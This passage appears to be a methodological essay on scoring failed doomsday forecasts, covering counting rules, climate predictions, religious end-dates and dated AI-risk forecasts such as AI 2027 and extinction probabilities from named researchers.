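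The forecaster who moved the blight to the roots could still do as Le Verrier did and make a new prediction that can be tested. Suppose they give an 80% chance that laboratories will find the fungus in at least 20% of root samples that summer, while plant scientists who doubt them give it 5%. If the laboratories do find it, the result favours the new claim by 16 to 1 and people should take the fungus seriously, but the forecast about the harvest still failed. If the forecaster instead says that no test can detect the fungus, the new claim cannot be scored.

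Lakatos set no time limit for giving up on a degenerating programme, because he accepted that it can recover. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) adds that neither he nor Popper gave enough thought to what people lose by ignoring results that refute a theory. The years they spend defending the old idea could have gone into a better one. That is a serious problem for a scientist choosing what to work on, or for a government deciding whose warnings to fund. A scorer has an easier job, which is only to keep the programme's record against its rivals. Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a struggling programme, provided that this record was public.

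## Counting the results: how the scoring rule changes the failure rate

Critics often say that doomsday forecasts have all been wrong. To check this, a scorer must first decide which claims to count, then add up the verdicts on them.

Suppose a scorer has collected 20 forecasts of catastrophe, made by 20 people about 20 different dangers. None of the catastrophes has happened. Nine forecasters said their disaster would happen by a certain year, and for six of them that year has passed. Four said "within our lifetimes". One of these four was speaking in 1930, to an audience whose young adults could expect to live into the 1980s. Another four gave no date. The other three said there was a 10% chance that their disaster would happen by a year that has now passed.

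The table counts these claims under three rules. One treats every unfulfilled claim as failed, one counts only claims whose deadline has passed, and one counts only expired claims that were also categorical.

| Kind of claim | Everything unfulfilled | Expired only | Expired and categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen, date passed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Will happen, date ahead | 3 | – | – |
| "Within our lifetimes", expired | 1 | 1 | 1 |
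| "Within our lifetimes", still open | 3 | – | – |
| No date | 4 | – | – |
| 10% chance, date passed | 3 | 3 | – |
| **Record** | **0 of 20** | **0 of 10** | **0 of 7** |
| 95% upper limit on the true success rate | 14% | 26% | 35% |

The failure rate is 100% in every column, but it is based on 20 claims in one column and 7 in another. Someone defending the forecasters could also mix the columns, dividing the 7 clear failures by all 20 claims to report that only about a third of the forecasts failed, which would suggest that the rest came true.

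### Which claims belong in the count

If a scorer counts every unfulfilled forecast as failed, then in 2026 they must mark a forecast of disaster by 2060 as wrong. If the disaster then struck in 2040, they would have to change that score from failure to success.

Commentators do use this rule. In 2018 Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecast for the 1970s had failed, told the Guardian that a collapse of civilisation was "a near certainty in the next few decades" (Carrington, 2018, *Interview with Paul Ehrlich*). He said much the same on television in 2023. After his death, Lasee (2026) quoted the 2023 warning in *Paul Ehrlich’s Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media’s Climate Alarmism Double Standard* and wrote that all of his doom predictions were wrong. But if "the next few decades" means about thirty years, the 2018 claim is pending until the end of 2048. The magazine Reason was just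 as hostile to Ehrlich but more careful, and applied the phrase "spectacular failure" only to his earlier prophecies.

Counting only expired claims avoids that mistake. In 2019, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much climate regulation, published a collection of environmental predictions. The collection stated that none of the apocalyptic ones "with due dates as of today" had come true, according to The Washington Times (2019). That wording correctly excludes claims that have not yet expired.

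The expired-only rule still mishandles percentages because it counts a 10% forecast as a failure, just like an unqualified prediction of famine. The three 10% forecasts together implied 0.3 expected events and, if the events were independent, a 73% chance (0.9³) that none would happen.

Counting only expired categorical claims is best for a headline figure, because every claim counted would have come true by now if its author was right. The scorer separately reports the forecasts given as percentages (0.3 events expected, none seen) and the ten claims still pending. The rule's weakness is that a forecaster can stay out of the count by dropping the date or adding a "may". Printing the number of pending and unscorable claims next to the headline figure makes these omissions visible.

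If a claim comes true before its deadline, the scorer should report it separately and add it to the rate only when the deadline arrives, along with any failures due by the same date. Only successes can be settled early, so adding claims as they are settled biases the rate towards success. For example, if one of the three claims with a future date came true next year, a scorer who added it at once would report 1 success in 8.

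### What a run of failures can show

The upper limits in the table come from a formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive it as follows. If each of n forecasts has the same chance p of coming true, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

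1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For seven forecasts this gives 35%. The "rule of 3" would give 3/7, or 43%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that shortcut only for samples above 30.

These limits assume that the claims are independent, which is why the example has 20 people and 20 dangers. If the seven failures had come from one person who kept re-dating the same blight, they would be closer to a single case, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 95% and so rules out almost nothing. The formula also assumes that every claim was equally likely to come true, which is doubtful for any collection that mixes famines with asteroids.

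Even if the claims are independent, seven failures are weaker evidence against such forecasts than most people would guess. If one in ten came true in the long run, there would still be a 48% chance of seeing none in the first seven. A 10% success rate would be a very poor record for people who said they were certain, but a 10% chance of catastrophe would still be an excellent reason to listen to them.

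The worst rule gives the lowest limit, 14%, which looks precise only because the rule counts ten unfinished claims as finished. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that a drug had no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Someone who reads "0 of 20" should likewise ask how many of the 20 claims were finished.

### Seventy-nine climate forecasts

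In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University applied this kind of counting to 79 forecasts that climate change would cause an apocalypse. The forecasts went back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and by the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had expired, all without an apocalypse. The university published the main figures in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

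The university's account says only that the two researchers "collected" the forecasts. The 61% depends on how they searched, because a researcher who starts from newspaper articles about failed predictions will find more failures than one who reads every speech on climate from a given year.

The 11 forecasts made before 2000 looked an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 made later looked an average of 21 years ahead. Rode and Fischbeck take this to mean that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar cluster in predictions of human-level AI. But the 79 apocalyptic forecasts did not all look about 20 years ahead. Even if all 11 early forecasts had expired by the end of 2020, 37 of the 68 later ones had too, and none of those 37 can have looked much more than 20 years ahead. If they averaged ten years, the remaining 31 must have averaged about 34. Forecasts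 with short deadlines expire first, so a record of expired claims mostly covers people who expected disaster soon and is weaker evidence about those who expected it in 2050.

A steady average also doesn't show that anyone postponed their predicted date. The average can stay at 20 years because different people each name a date 20 years ahead and never change it.

About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results online. Rode and Fischbeck therefore suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". That is plausible, but scientists may also be less famous than the non-scientists, which could explain why their forecasts got less attention.

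They conclude that apocalyptic forecasts are counterproductive. Forecasters tie a well-supported prediction (the sea will rise) to a far less certain one (the flooding will be apocalyptic), so repeated failures, they argue, make people doubt the underlying science, much of which is solid. They advise scientists to regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions with stated uncertainty, so that the public can learn how accurate they are. They also say that presenting scientists as unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but reduces their credibility. The advice is good for scorers too. The claim about lost trust is argued more than shown, since their figures measure how visible forecasts are, not what people believed after reading them.

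### Coding the 79 under the same rules

Fischbeck said that "all of the expired forecasts were wrong". The rules used for the 20 invented claims would not count all of them as wrong. About 34 of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty, but the published figures don't show how many of those had expired. The number could be anywhere from 3, if all 31 unexpired forecasts were unhedged, to 34, if none were.

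| Rule | Record | Upper limit, if the claims were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything unfulfilled | 0 of 79 | 4% |
| Expired only | 0 of 48 | 6% |
| Expired, with no uncertainty mentioned | 0 of somewhere from 3 to 34 | Between 8% and 63% |

The bottom row still only approximates the number of expired categorical claims. Fischbeck was talking about uncertainty over the date, and a forecaster who writes "around 2015" loosens the deadline without expressing any doubt that the disaster will come. Such a claim counts as failed once the loose deadline has passed, so the true number could be above 34. But some unhedged claims probably depended on a condition, and those might be void, so the number could also be lower.

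The claims are also far from independent. All 48 expired forecasts were about the same planet and climate over the same fifty years, so a global collapse in 1995 could have fulfilled many of them at once.

Coding a single forecaster shows how much depends on the definition of "expired". The university's release calls Prince Charles, now King Charles III, a serial failed forecaster who repeated his prediction "with a new definitive end date" when the old one ran out. His best-known warning comes from a speech in Rio de Janeiro, which Hello! (2009) dates to March 12 of that year. In *Less Than 100 Months to Act*, he said the world had under a hundred months to change its behaviour "before we risk catastrophic climate change". That July, in *Facing the Future*, he said 96 months were left "to take the necessary steps to avert irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse". At the Paris climate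 talks in 2015, he said some 80 of the hundred months had gone, as Energy Voice reported.

All three speeches point to about July 2017, so they count as one claim. A scorer who counted each speech separately would have recorded three.

July 2017 was also a deadline for action and not for collapse. If the world failed to act in time, the collapse could come in 2060 and still fit what he said. The July 2009 version is therefore a conditional forecast with no date for the event. It is pending if the world didn't take the necessary steps and void if it did. The March version has only the word "risk" and is unscorable. (The Independent shortened the July version to 96 months "to avert" the collapse, which is easier to mistake for a date when the collapse arrives.)

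Another quotation fits the charge better. The Spectator Australia's *Climate change stripped bare* (2019) quotes him as warning in 2008 of "a series of natural disasters within 18 months" unless there was urgent action to save the rainforests. The warning has a deadline but no threshold for how many disasters, or how severe, would count. Some series of natural disasters happens in any 18 months, so the claim is as uninformative as a forecast of a small earthquake somewhere in the United States.

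Under these rules, none of the warnings is a clear failure, though that is not to his credit. The Spectator Australia also reports that in July 2019 he gave world leaders "18 critical months" to solve climate change, which does count against him. If the deadline he set in 2009 was right and the world missed it, the time for action had already ended two years earlier. The scorer can record this as a postponed deadline for action, and readers can reasonably trust his next one less.

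### Lists of dated doomsdays

Many people get their impression of the record from popular lists of dates on which somebody expected the world to end. These lists are a bad source for a failure rate, but a useful starting point for finding original statements.

A list arranged by date leaves out claims without one. Of the 20 invented claims, 12 have a calendar date, and 9 of those dates have passed. A reader of the list would find that three-quarters of its forecasts had expired, compared with half of the full collection. Lists also tend to omit the percentages, so the reader would probably count nine failures where a careful scorer would find six.

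A forecast that something will happen "within our lifetimes" gets onto such a list only if somebody supplies a date. George Rapp, who founded a religious community in Pennsylvania, preached that Jesus would return in his lifetime, and his prediction can be listed under August 7, 1847, the day he died. If somebody made the same prediction last year and is still alive, it can't be listed because it has no date yet. Rode and Fischbeck's set has a similar gap, since they calculated how far ahead all 79 forecasts looked and so must have had a date for each. They also report that unhedged forecasts are easier to find online. If so, a list compiled by searching the web will include too many unhedged forecasts as well as too many dated ones.

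Some entries are not failures at all. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a calculation in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on about November 13, 2026, if it went on growing as it had. That date passed three weeks ago, and it is tempting to add it to the pile. But population growth fell away from their curve in the 1990s, so the condition was not met and the forecast is void. (One suspects that they were not expecting infinitely many people.)

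Repeated dates inflate the total further. Four Americans who predicted the Rapture or the return of Jesus show how far this can go.

| Forecaster | Predicted dates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert W. Armstrong | 1936, 1943, 1972, 1975 | 4 |
| Edgar Whisenant | September and October 1988, September 1989, 1993, 1994 | 5 |
| Harold Camping | Three dates in September and October 1994, March 1995, May and October 2011 | 6 |
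| Ronald Weinland | September 2011, May 2012, June 2019 | 3 |

Counting each date separately gives 0 successes in 18 forecasts, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 15%. Counting each forecaster once gives 0 in 4 and a limit of 53%. Even four may overstate the number of independent forecasts, since all four forecasters expected much the same event on the authority of the same book. Camping's total is debatable because he had announced from the start that the world would end in October 2011, five months after the Rapture in May. Every date still counts in his own record, as it does for anyone who repeatedly postpones a forecast.

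The worst problem is with lists that include only failures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute called its collection "Wrong again: 50 years of failed eco-pocalyptic predictions". A collection with that title would contain no successes even if most environmental predictions had come true, so readers can't infer the failure rate from the remark that none of the listed predictions did. Lists of predicted doomsdays can't include a fulfilled forecast of extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warn for a related reason against inferring from the Earth's long survival that such events are rare.

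### What to publish with a failure rate

Anyone who publishes a failure rate for forecasts of catastrophe should publish enough with it for a reader to recount the claims under another rule:

- how they found the claims, and the rule they used for counting one as failed
- how many claims are pending, void and unscorable, with any disputed ones listed separately
- the result under a stricter rule and a looser one
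- how many separate people or groups the claims came from, and how many separate dangers they concern

For the 20 invented claims, the statement might read:

> We counted a claim as failed if it said that a disaster would happen and its deadline passed without one. Seven claims failed and none came true. Ten are pending, and none is void or unscorable. Three more gave a 10% chance each, so we expected 0.3 events from them and saw none. If we had counted every expired claim, including these three, 0 of 10 would have come true instead of 0 of 7. If we had kept our rule but let "our lifetimes" run until the death of the last person then alive, the result would have been 0 of 6. The claims came from 20 people and concern 20 dangers.

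The alternative count of six comes from the 1930 claim, which would stay open until about 2050 if "our lifetimes" covered everyone alive in 1930. That reading would raise the upper limit from 35% to 39%, so the choice hardly matters here, though it might decide the result in a collection with thirty "lifetimes" claims.

If four of the seven failures came from one preacher, the statement should read "seven failures from four people", and the upper limit should be calculated from four. Grouping claims takes judgement, since two preachers who share a calendar may be closer to one source than two economists who share an office. The publisher should therefore release the list of claims, each labelled with its group, so that readers who disagree can regroup them.

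A newspaper doesn't have to print all this, as long as the full statement is available somewhere. "All seven definite forecasts that have fallen due were wrong, and ten more are still open" would fit in a headline, and it is much harder to misread than "0 for 20".

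## AI-risk claims with a stated date

Some dated forecasts about AI concern when it will be able to do something, such as replace a company's research staff, and others concern when it will cause a disaster. Critics often report a missed capability date as a failed prediction of disaster, so the scorer has to separate the two kinds of forecast first.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they give a "timeline": AI has a particular capability, affects the physical world, takes over AI research, passes the point where human decisions stop mattering, is visibly in charge, or has killed everyone. The early events could happen without the later ones.

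The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made dated forecasts about both AI capability and human extinction. In 2023 he predicted, without much confidence, that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. This capability forecast stays pending until 2043, although critics were calling him alarmist within two years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity "in the next 20 years". That deadline falls in 2045 at the latest, so the extinction forecast is pending too.

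### What *AI 2027* predicted

The best-known dated forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with figures for computing power, revenue and test scores along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors called it their best guess and said they aimed to predict accurately. In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

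The story then splits into two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, companies race ahead and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage describing these deaths. If people are still alive on January 1, 2028, that won't make the second ending a failed forecast, even for a reader who takes it as a flat prediction.

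Nor did the authors say that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The median is the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not. The two can be years apart when a forecaster thinks AGI might take a very long time, as in these invented figures:

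| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 74% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. Somebody with these views could honestly call a scenario "AI 2027" and still expect to reach 2028 without AGI.

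The note appeared two years before the end of 2027, so it was not a reinterpretation after a missed forecast. The technical forecast published alongside the scenario in April 2025 had also already given a wide spread of dates. But the scenario's title contains a single year, so it is unsurprising that people remember that year.

*AI 2027* contains one categorical claim with a date. In its first sentence, it predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The decade ends in April 2035, so the claim is still pending. The threshold is loose, but the claim would clearly fail if AI changed little by then.

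### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) checked the part of the AI 2027 scenario whose dates had passed. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
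| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Pace can be measured using OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, compared with about two months in the scenario, so by this measure events moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

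Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the story's predicted pace and judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised the figure to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

Forecasters who grade themselves tend to be generous, as Ray Kurzweil was, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's main grading choice lowered their February figure. They grouped the predictions by subject before averaging them. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% (or 84%, using the median), and they explained why they thought that a worse measure. They also put every prediction and result in a public spreadsheet.

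One forecast in *AI 2027* is harder to score because its graph contained an error. The graph showed the predicted growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve the report's model should have produced. A scorer should use the published curve, because that is what readers saw, and mention the other one.

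If the pace stayed at 65%, the events that the story placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. But the pace so far comes from the part of the story where progress is gradual. The rapid part begins when AI speeds up AI research, and a grade for 2025 is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

### Dates that moved both ways

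The authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, have revised their dates several times. A scorer who wants to log the changes has to watch the milestones, because the posts use three:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
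- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Medians for top-expert-dominating AI about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Kokotajlo gives 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
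| November 2026 | – | – | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The January dates were later than those the authors had held when *AI 2027* came out. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding, including results from newly tested models. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on a METR report about the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

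An honest forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. These forecasts moved later once and then earlier three times, each time with published reasons and before any deadline had passed. The preacher and the blight forecaster, by contrast, always postpone by another ten years. The ranges were also wide. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, so the median could shift considerably and still fall within that range.

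The November change is the doubtful one. In August, the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied, and within three months the team had to accept it. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised that much only about once in 25 tries, so this is evidence that the August model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss why it might have been. Mowshowitz is more critical and thinks that people who changed their minds after the report should have made much of the change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If he is right, an outsider could have guessed in August which way the forecast would move, and the test is meant to catch revisions that are predictable in this way. One such revision isn't enough to fail a forecaster, but a fourth and fifth in the same direction, each after news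 that others had already absorbed, would be.

### What would count as failed on January 1, 2028

The deadline for the November forecasts is the end of 2027. Because they are probabilities, strictly speaking they can be scored but cannot fail. "Likely" has no stated probability, but the intelligence staff Wark surveyed took "probably" to mean 60–80%, which is a reasonable substitute. The table gives the Brier scores at both ends of each range.

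| By the end of 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (60–80%) | Top-expert-dominating AI (35–65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 0.16 to 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.12 |
| Only the AI researcher arrives | 0.16 to 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Neither arrives, and nobody slowed down | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Neither arrives, after a substantial deliberate slowdown | Void | Void |

Most people would call the third row a failure, and for the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher they would be nearly right. A categorical version, such as "a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027", would have failed. The headline of the November post, that the "intelligence explosion" looks like happening in 2027 after all, comes close to that version. A scorer should use the forecast in the text, but readers who saw only the headline can fairly complain.

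The last row comes from the team's November assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August they had made the stricter assumption that development would go as fast as was technically feasible, which even a small voluntary delay would break. Both conditions are legitimate because the team published them before the deadline, but they set no threshold for "substantial". If one company pauses training for six weeks and its rivals carry on, a friendly scorer could call the forecast void while a hostile one could call it a miss.

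The team is also publicly asking for a slowdown, so it would be wise to set the threshold now. The condition could count as failed if the leading companies, by agreement or by law, hold back their most advanced systems for at least three months in total. A delay caused by a shortage of chips or money would not count, because nobody would have chosen it.

The milestone is hard to observe because it depends on what a company would prefer, and no company will dismiss its researchers to test that preference. A scorer could survey the researchers instead. OpenAI has already asked its staff how much of their team they would give up to keep the newest AI. Asking a similar question in December 2027 would show how close they are to being willing to give up the whole team.

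Nothing in the table concerns deaths. The November post warns that using a misaligned AI researcher (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) to build better AI would leave people in an "extremely bad position". It gives no date for what would follow, so people still being alive at the start of 2028 will not count against the warning.

### A dissent from November 2026

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind about what followed from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that the report is about AI speeding up AI research. It has no evidence on whether an AI that is superb at AI research would soon be superb at everything else. People who expect slow progress usually think that getting from AI research to everything else is the hard step, because it needs data from outside AI research,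 so the report gives them no reason to change their view.

He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR did not rule out growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments as another cause. A company ought to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and in one model, doubling the growth of that power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

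In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he suspects the researchers would deny this. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

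This is a good but imperfect check on the polls. The OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. The two companies may also differ. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher than 1.3.

Tadepalli says superintelligence in 2027 isn't likely but gives no probability. This makes the disagreement harder to score than it looks, because a member of the AI Futures Project at the 35% end of the range doesn't think it likely either. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the update, also puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If Tadepalli meant 20%, the absence of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 would favour him over someone who said 50% by 1.6 to 1, and its arrival would favour the other person by 2.5 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than a quiet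 year provides about most forecasts of catastrophe.

### "Maybe 20%" within a year

In response to the November update, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw a "very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would "prevent you from going about life normally" (quoted by wennerberg).

The rest of the sentence lists how this could happen: you might be dead or enslaved, or suffering from "collateral damage", such as the release of biological weapons or the start of major wars. This is much broader than human extinction, so reporting the figure as a 20% chance of extinction changes the forecast. A war that closed schools and airports for months could fulfil the original forecast even if nearly everybody survived. A scorer would need to decide who "you" are, since a war may ruin life in one country and not in another, and how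 directly misaligned AI must have caused the harm.

Recording a claim starts with finding the original, because later reports can disagree about who said it. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes almost the same sentence to Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and places it in a public lecture. Shlegeris is the more likely author, because wennerberg's quotation is earlier and fuller and comes with a New York Times reporter's reply to Shlegeris's post. The post and the recording of the lecture would settle the question. The score will be the same whoever said it, but it has to go on the right person's record.

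Shlegeris's 20% forecast is pending until about November 11, 2027. If no such event has happened by then, its Brier score will be 0.04, and the evidence will favour someone who said 1% by only 1.24 to 1 (99% against 80%). If the event does happen, the evidence will favour Shlegeris by 20 to 1. If he repeated the forecast every November and nothing happened for ten years, the evidence would favour the 1% forecaster by about 8 to 1, and Shlegeris's repetition of the forecast would start to be a serious objection to it.

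Christiano made dated forecasts of his own that month. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026), he says that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This is a conditional forecast of what an AI could do, and an AI that could overthrow a government might not do so.

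In the lecture, Christiano also compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Wilkins quotes him stating that condition but no date. Wilkins's opening sentence, however, drops the condition and applies the coin flip to "the next year or so". A scorer who relied on that sentence would be judging a forecast due in 2027 that Christiano may never have made.

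### More than 10% within a decade

On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend), posted a reply to a colleague who had resigned over safety. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reprinted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

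The event is extinction and the deadline is September 9, 2036, so most of the record is easy to fill in. The difficulty is that summaries changed the post's wording. Maxwell's first paragraph says that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition the post doesn't contain. If a scorer copied that condition and companies then adopted some safeguards, the forecast would wrongly become void. The headline also drops "more than". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* keeps "more than" but puts "could" inside the probability, so the 10% might refer to AI having the ability to kill everyone, even if it never does. In the post, "it" more naturally means the killing.

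Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower limit. If people are still here in 2036, the forecast scored at 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, the same as the 10% blight forecast. If Hubinger privately meant 30%, the score should be 0.09. The three months that have passed are almost no evidence for or against the forecast.

The colleague, Jacob Coxon, had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This statement has a date, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it is only about what other people believe "could" happen.

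### Eliezer Yudkowsky's dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. He made his earliest dated forecasts when he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would exist by 2010. He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and hoped superhuman AI would arrive first. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

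Neither technology arrived by its forecast date, which was the end of 2010 for the first and the end of 2020 for the second. The second forecast was a hopeful one about a capability, so it was not a failed prediction of doom. The disaster in the first depended on the nanotechnology existing, so on a strict reading that prediction is void. A critic could reasonably read its two parts together as "the world will probably end soon after 2010 unless AI saves it", but the failed warning would still be about nanotechnology.

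Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat whatever he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This clearly withdraws the views in those essays and should affect how much anybody relies on them, but the scorer still has to record the failed forecasts as his.

In February 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Guardian that "our current remaining timeline looks more like five years than 50 years". The newspaper explained that he meant the time until machines bring about the end of everything. That phrase alone is very loose, because any period under about 27 years is closer to five than to 50. But he added that it could be two years or ten, which puts the latest deadline at February 2034. The claim is still pending, and marking it as failed in 2029 would be a mistake. He also said he was giving a "sense" of the probabilities under pressure, so even in 2034 it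 would not be a clean categorical failure.

### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan bet on whether AI would end the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

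The arrangement works like a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Doubling the money after inflation over 13 years is equivalent to an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who cared only about the expected sum, and could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, would accept if they put the chance of the world ending by 2030 above about 35%. If they could otherwise borrow at the rate of inflation, that chance would have to be above 50%. The money is useful to the pessimist only if they spend it before the world ends, and the optimist has to trust them to repay it.

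Yudkowsky said at the time that his bet with Caplan on the world ending by 2030 did not necessarily express a strong opinion, so the bet doesn't establish that he gave that outcome at least a 35% chance. Caplan had won all his public bets up to then, and Yudkowsky joked that he was using this luck to keep the world going until 2030. He added that 2030 was the most he felt he could reasonably ask for. The bet is pending. If Yudkowsky pays in 2030, he will have lost the bet, but a scorer can't count that as a failed forecast with a probability he never stated.

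### Have AI-safety advocates cried wolf?

In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among advocates of AI safety. AI companies kept releasing new systems, no catastrophe followed, and people were starting to discount the warnings. A scorer can check this charge if it means that advocates gave dates for a catastrophe and the dates passed without one.

The strongest candidate for an expired warning about AI comes from Elon Musk. In a November 2014 comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year period ended in November 2024.

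| Claim | Event | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Misused nanotechnology destroys the world | 2010, for the technology | Void; failed on a harsher reading |
| Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" | November 2024 | Unscorable |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | AI leaves no humans on the Earth's surface | January 1, 2030 | Pending, as a bet |
| Yudkowsky, 2024 | AI ends everything | February 2034 | Pending |
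| Hinton, by 2025 | AI wipes out humanity (10%) | 2045 at the latest | Pending |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans (more than 10%) | September 2036 | Pending |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI prevents normal life (20%) | November 2027 | Pending |

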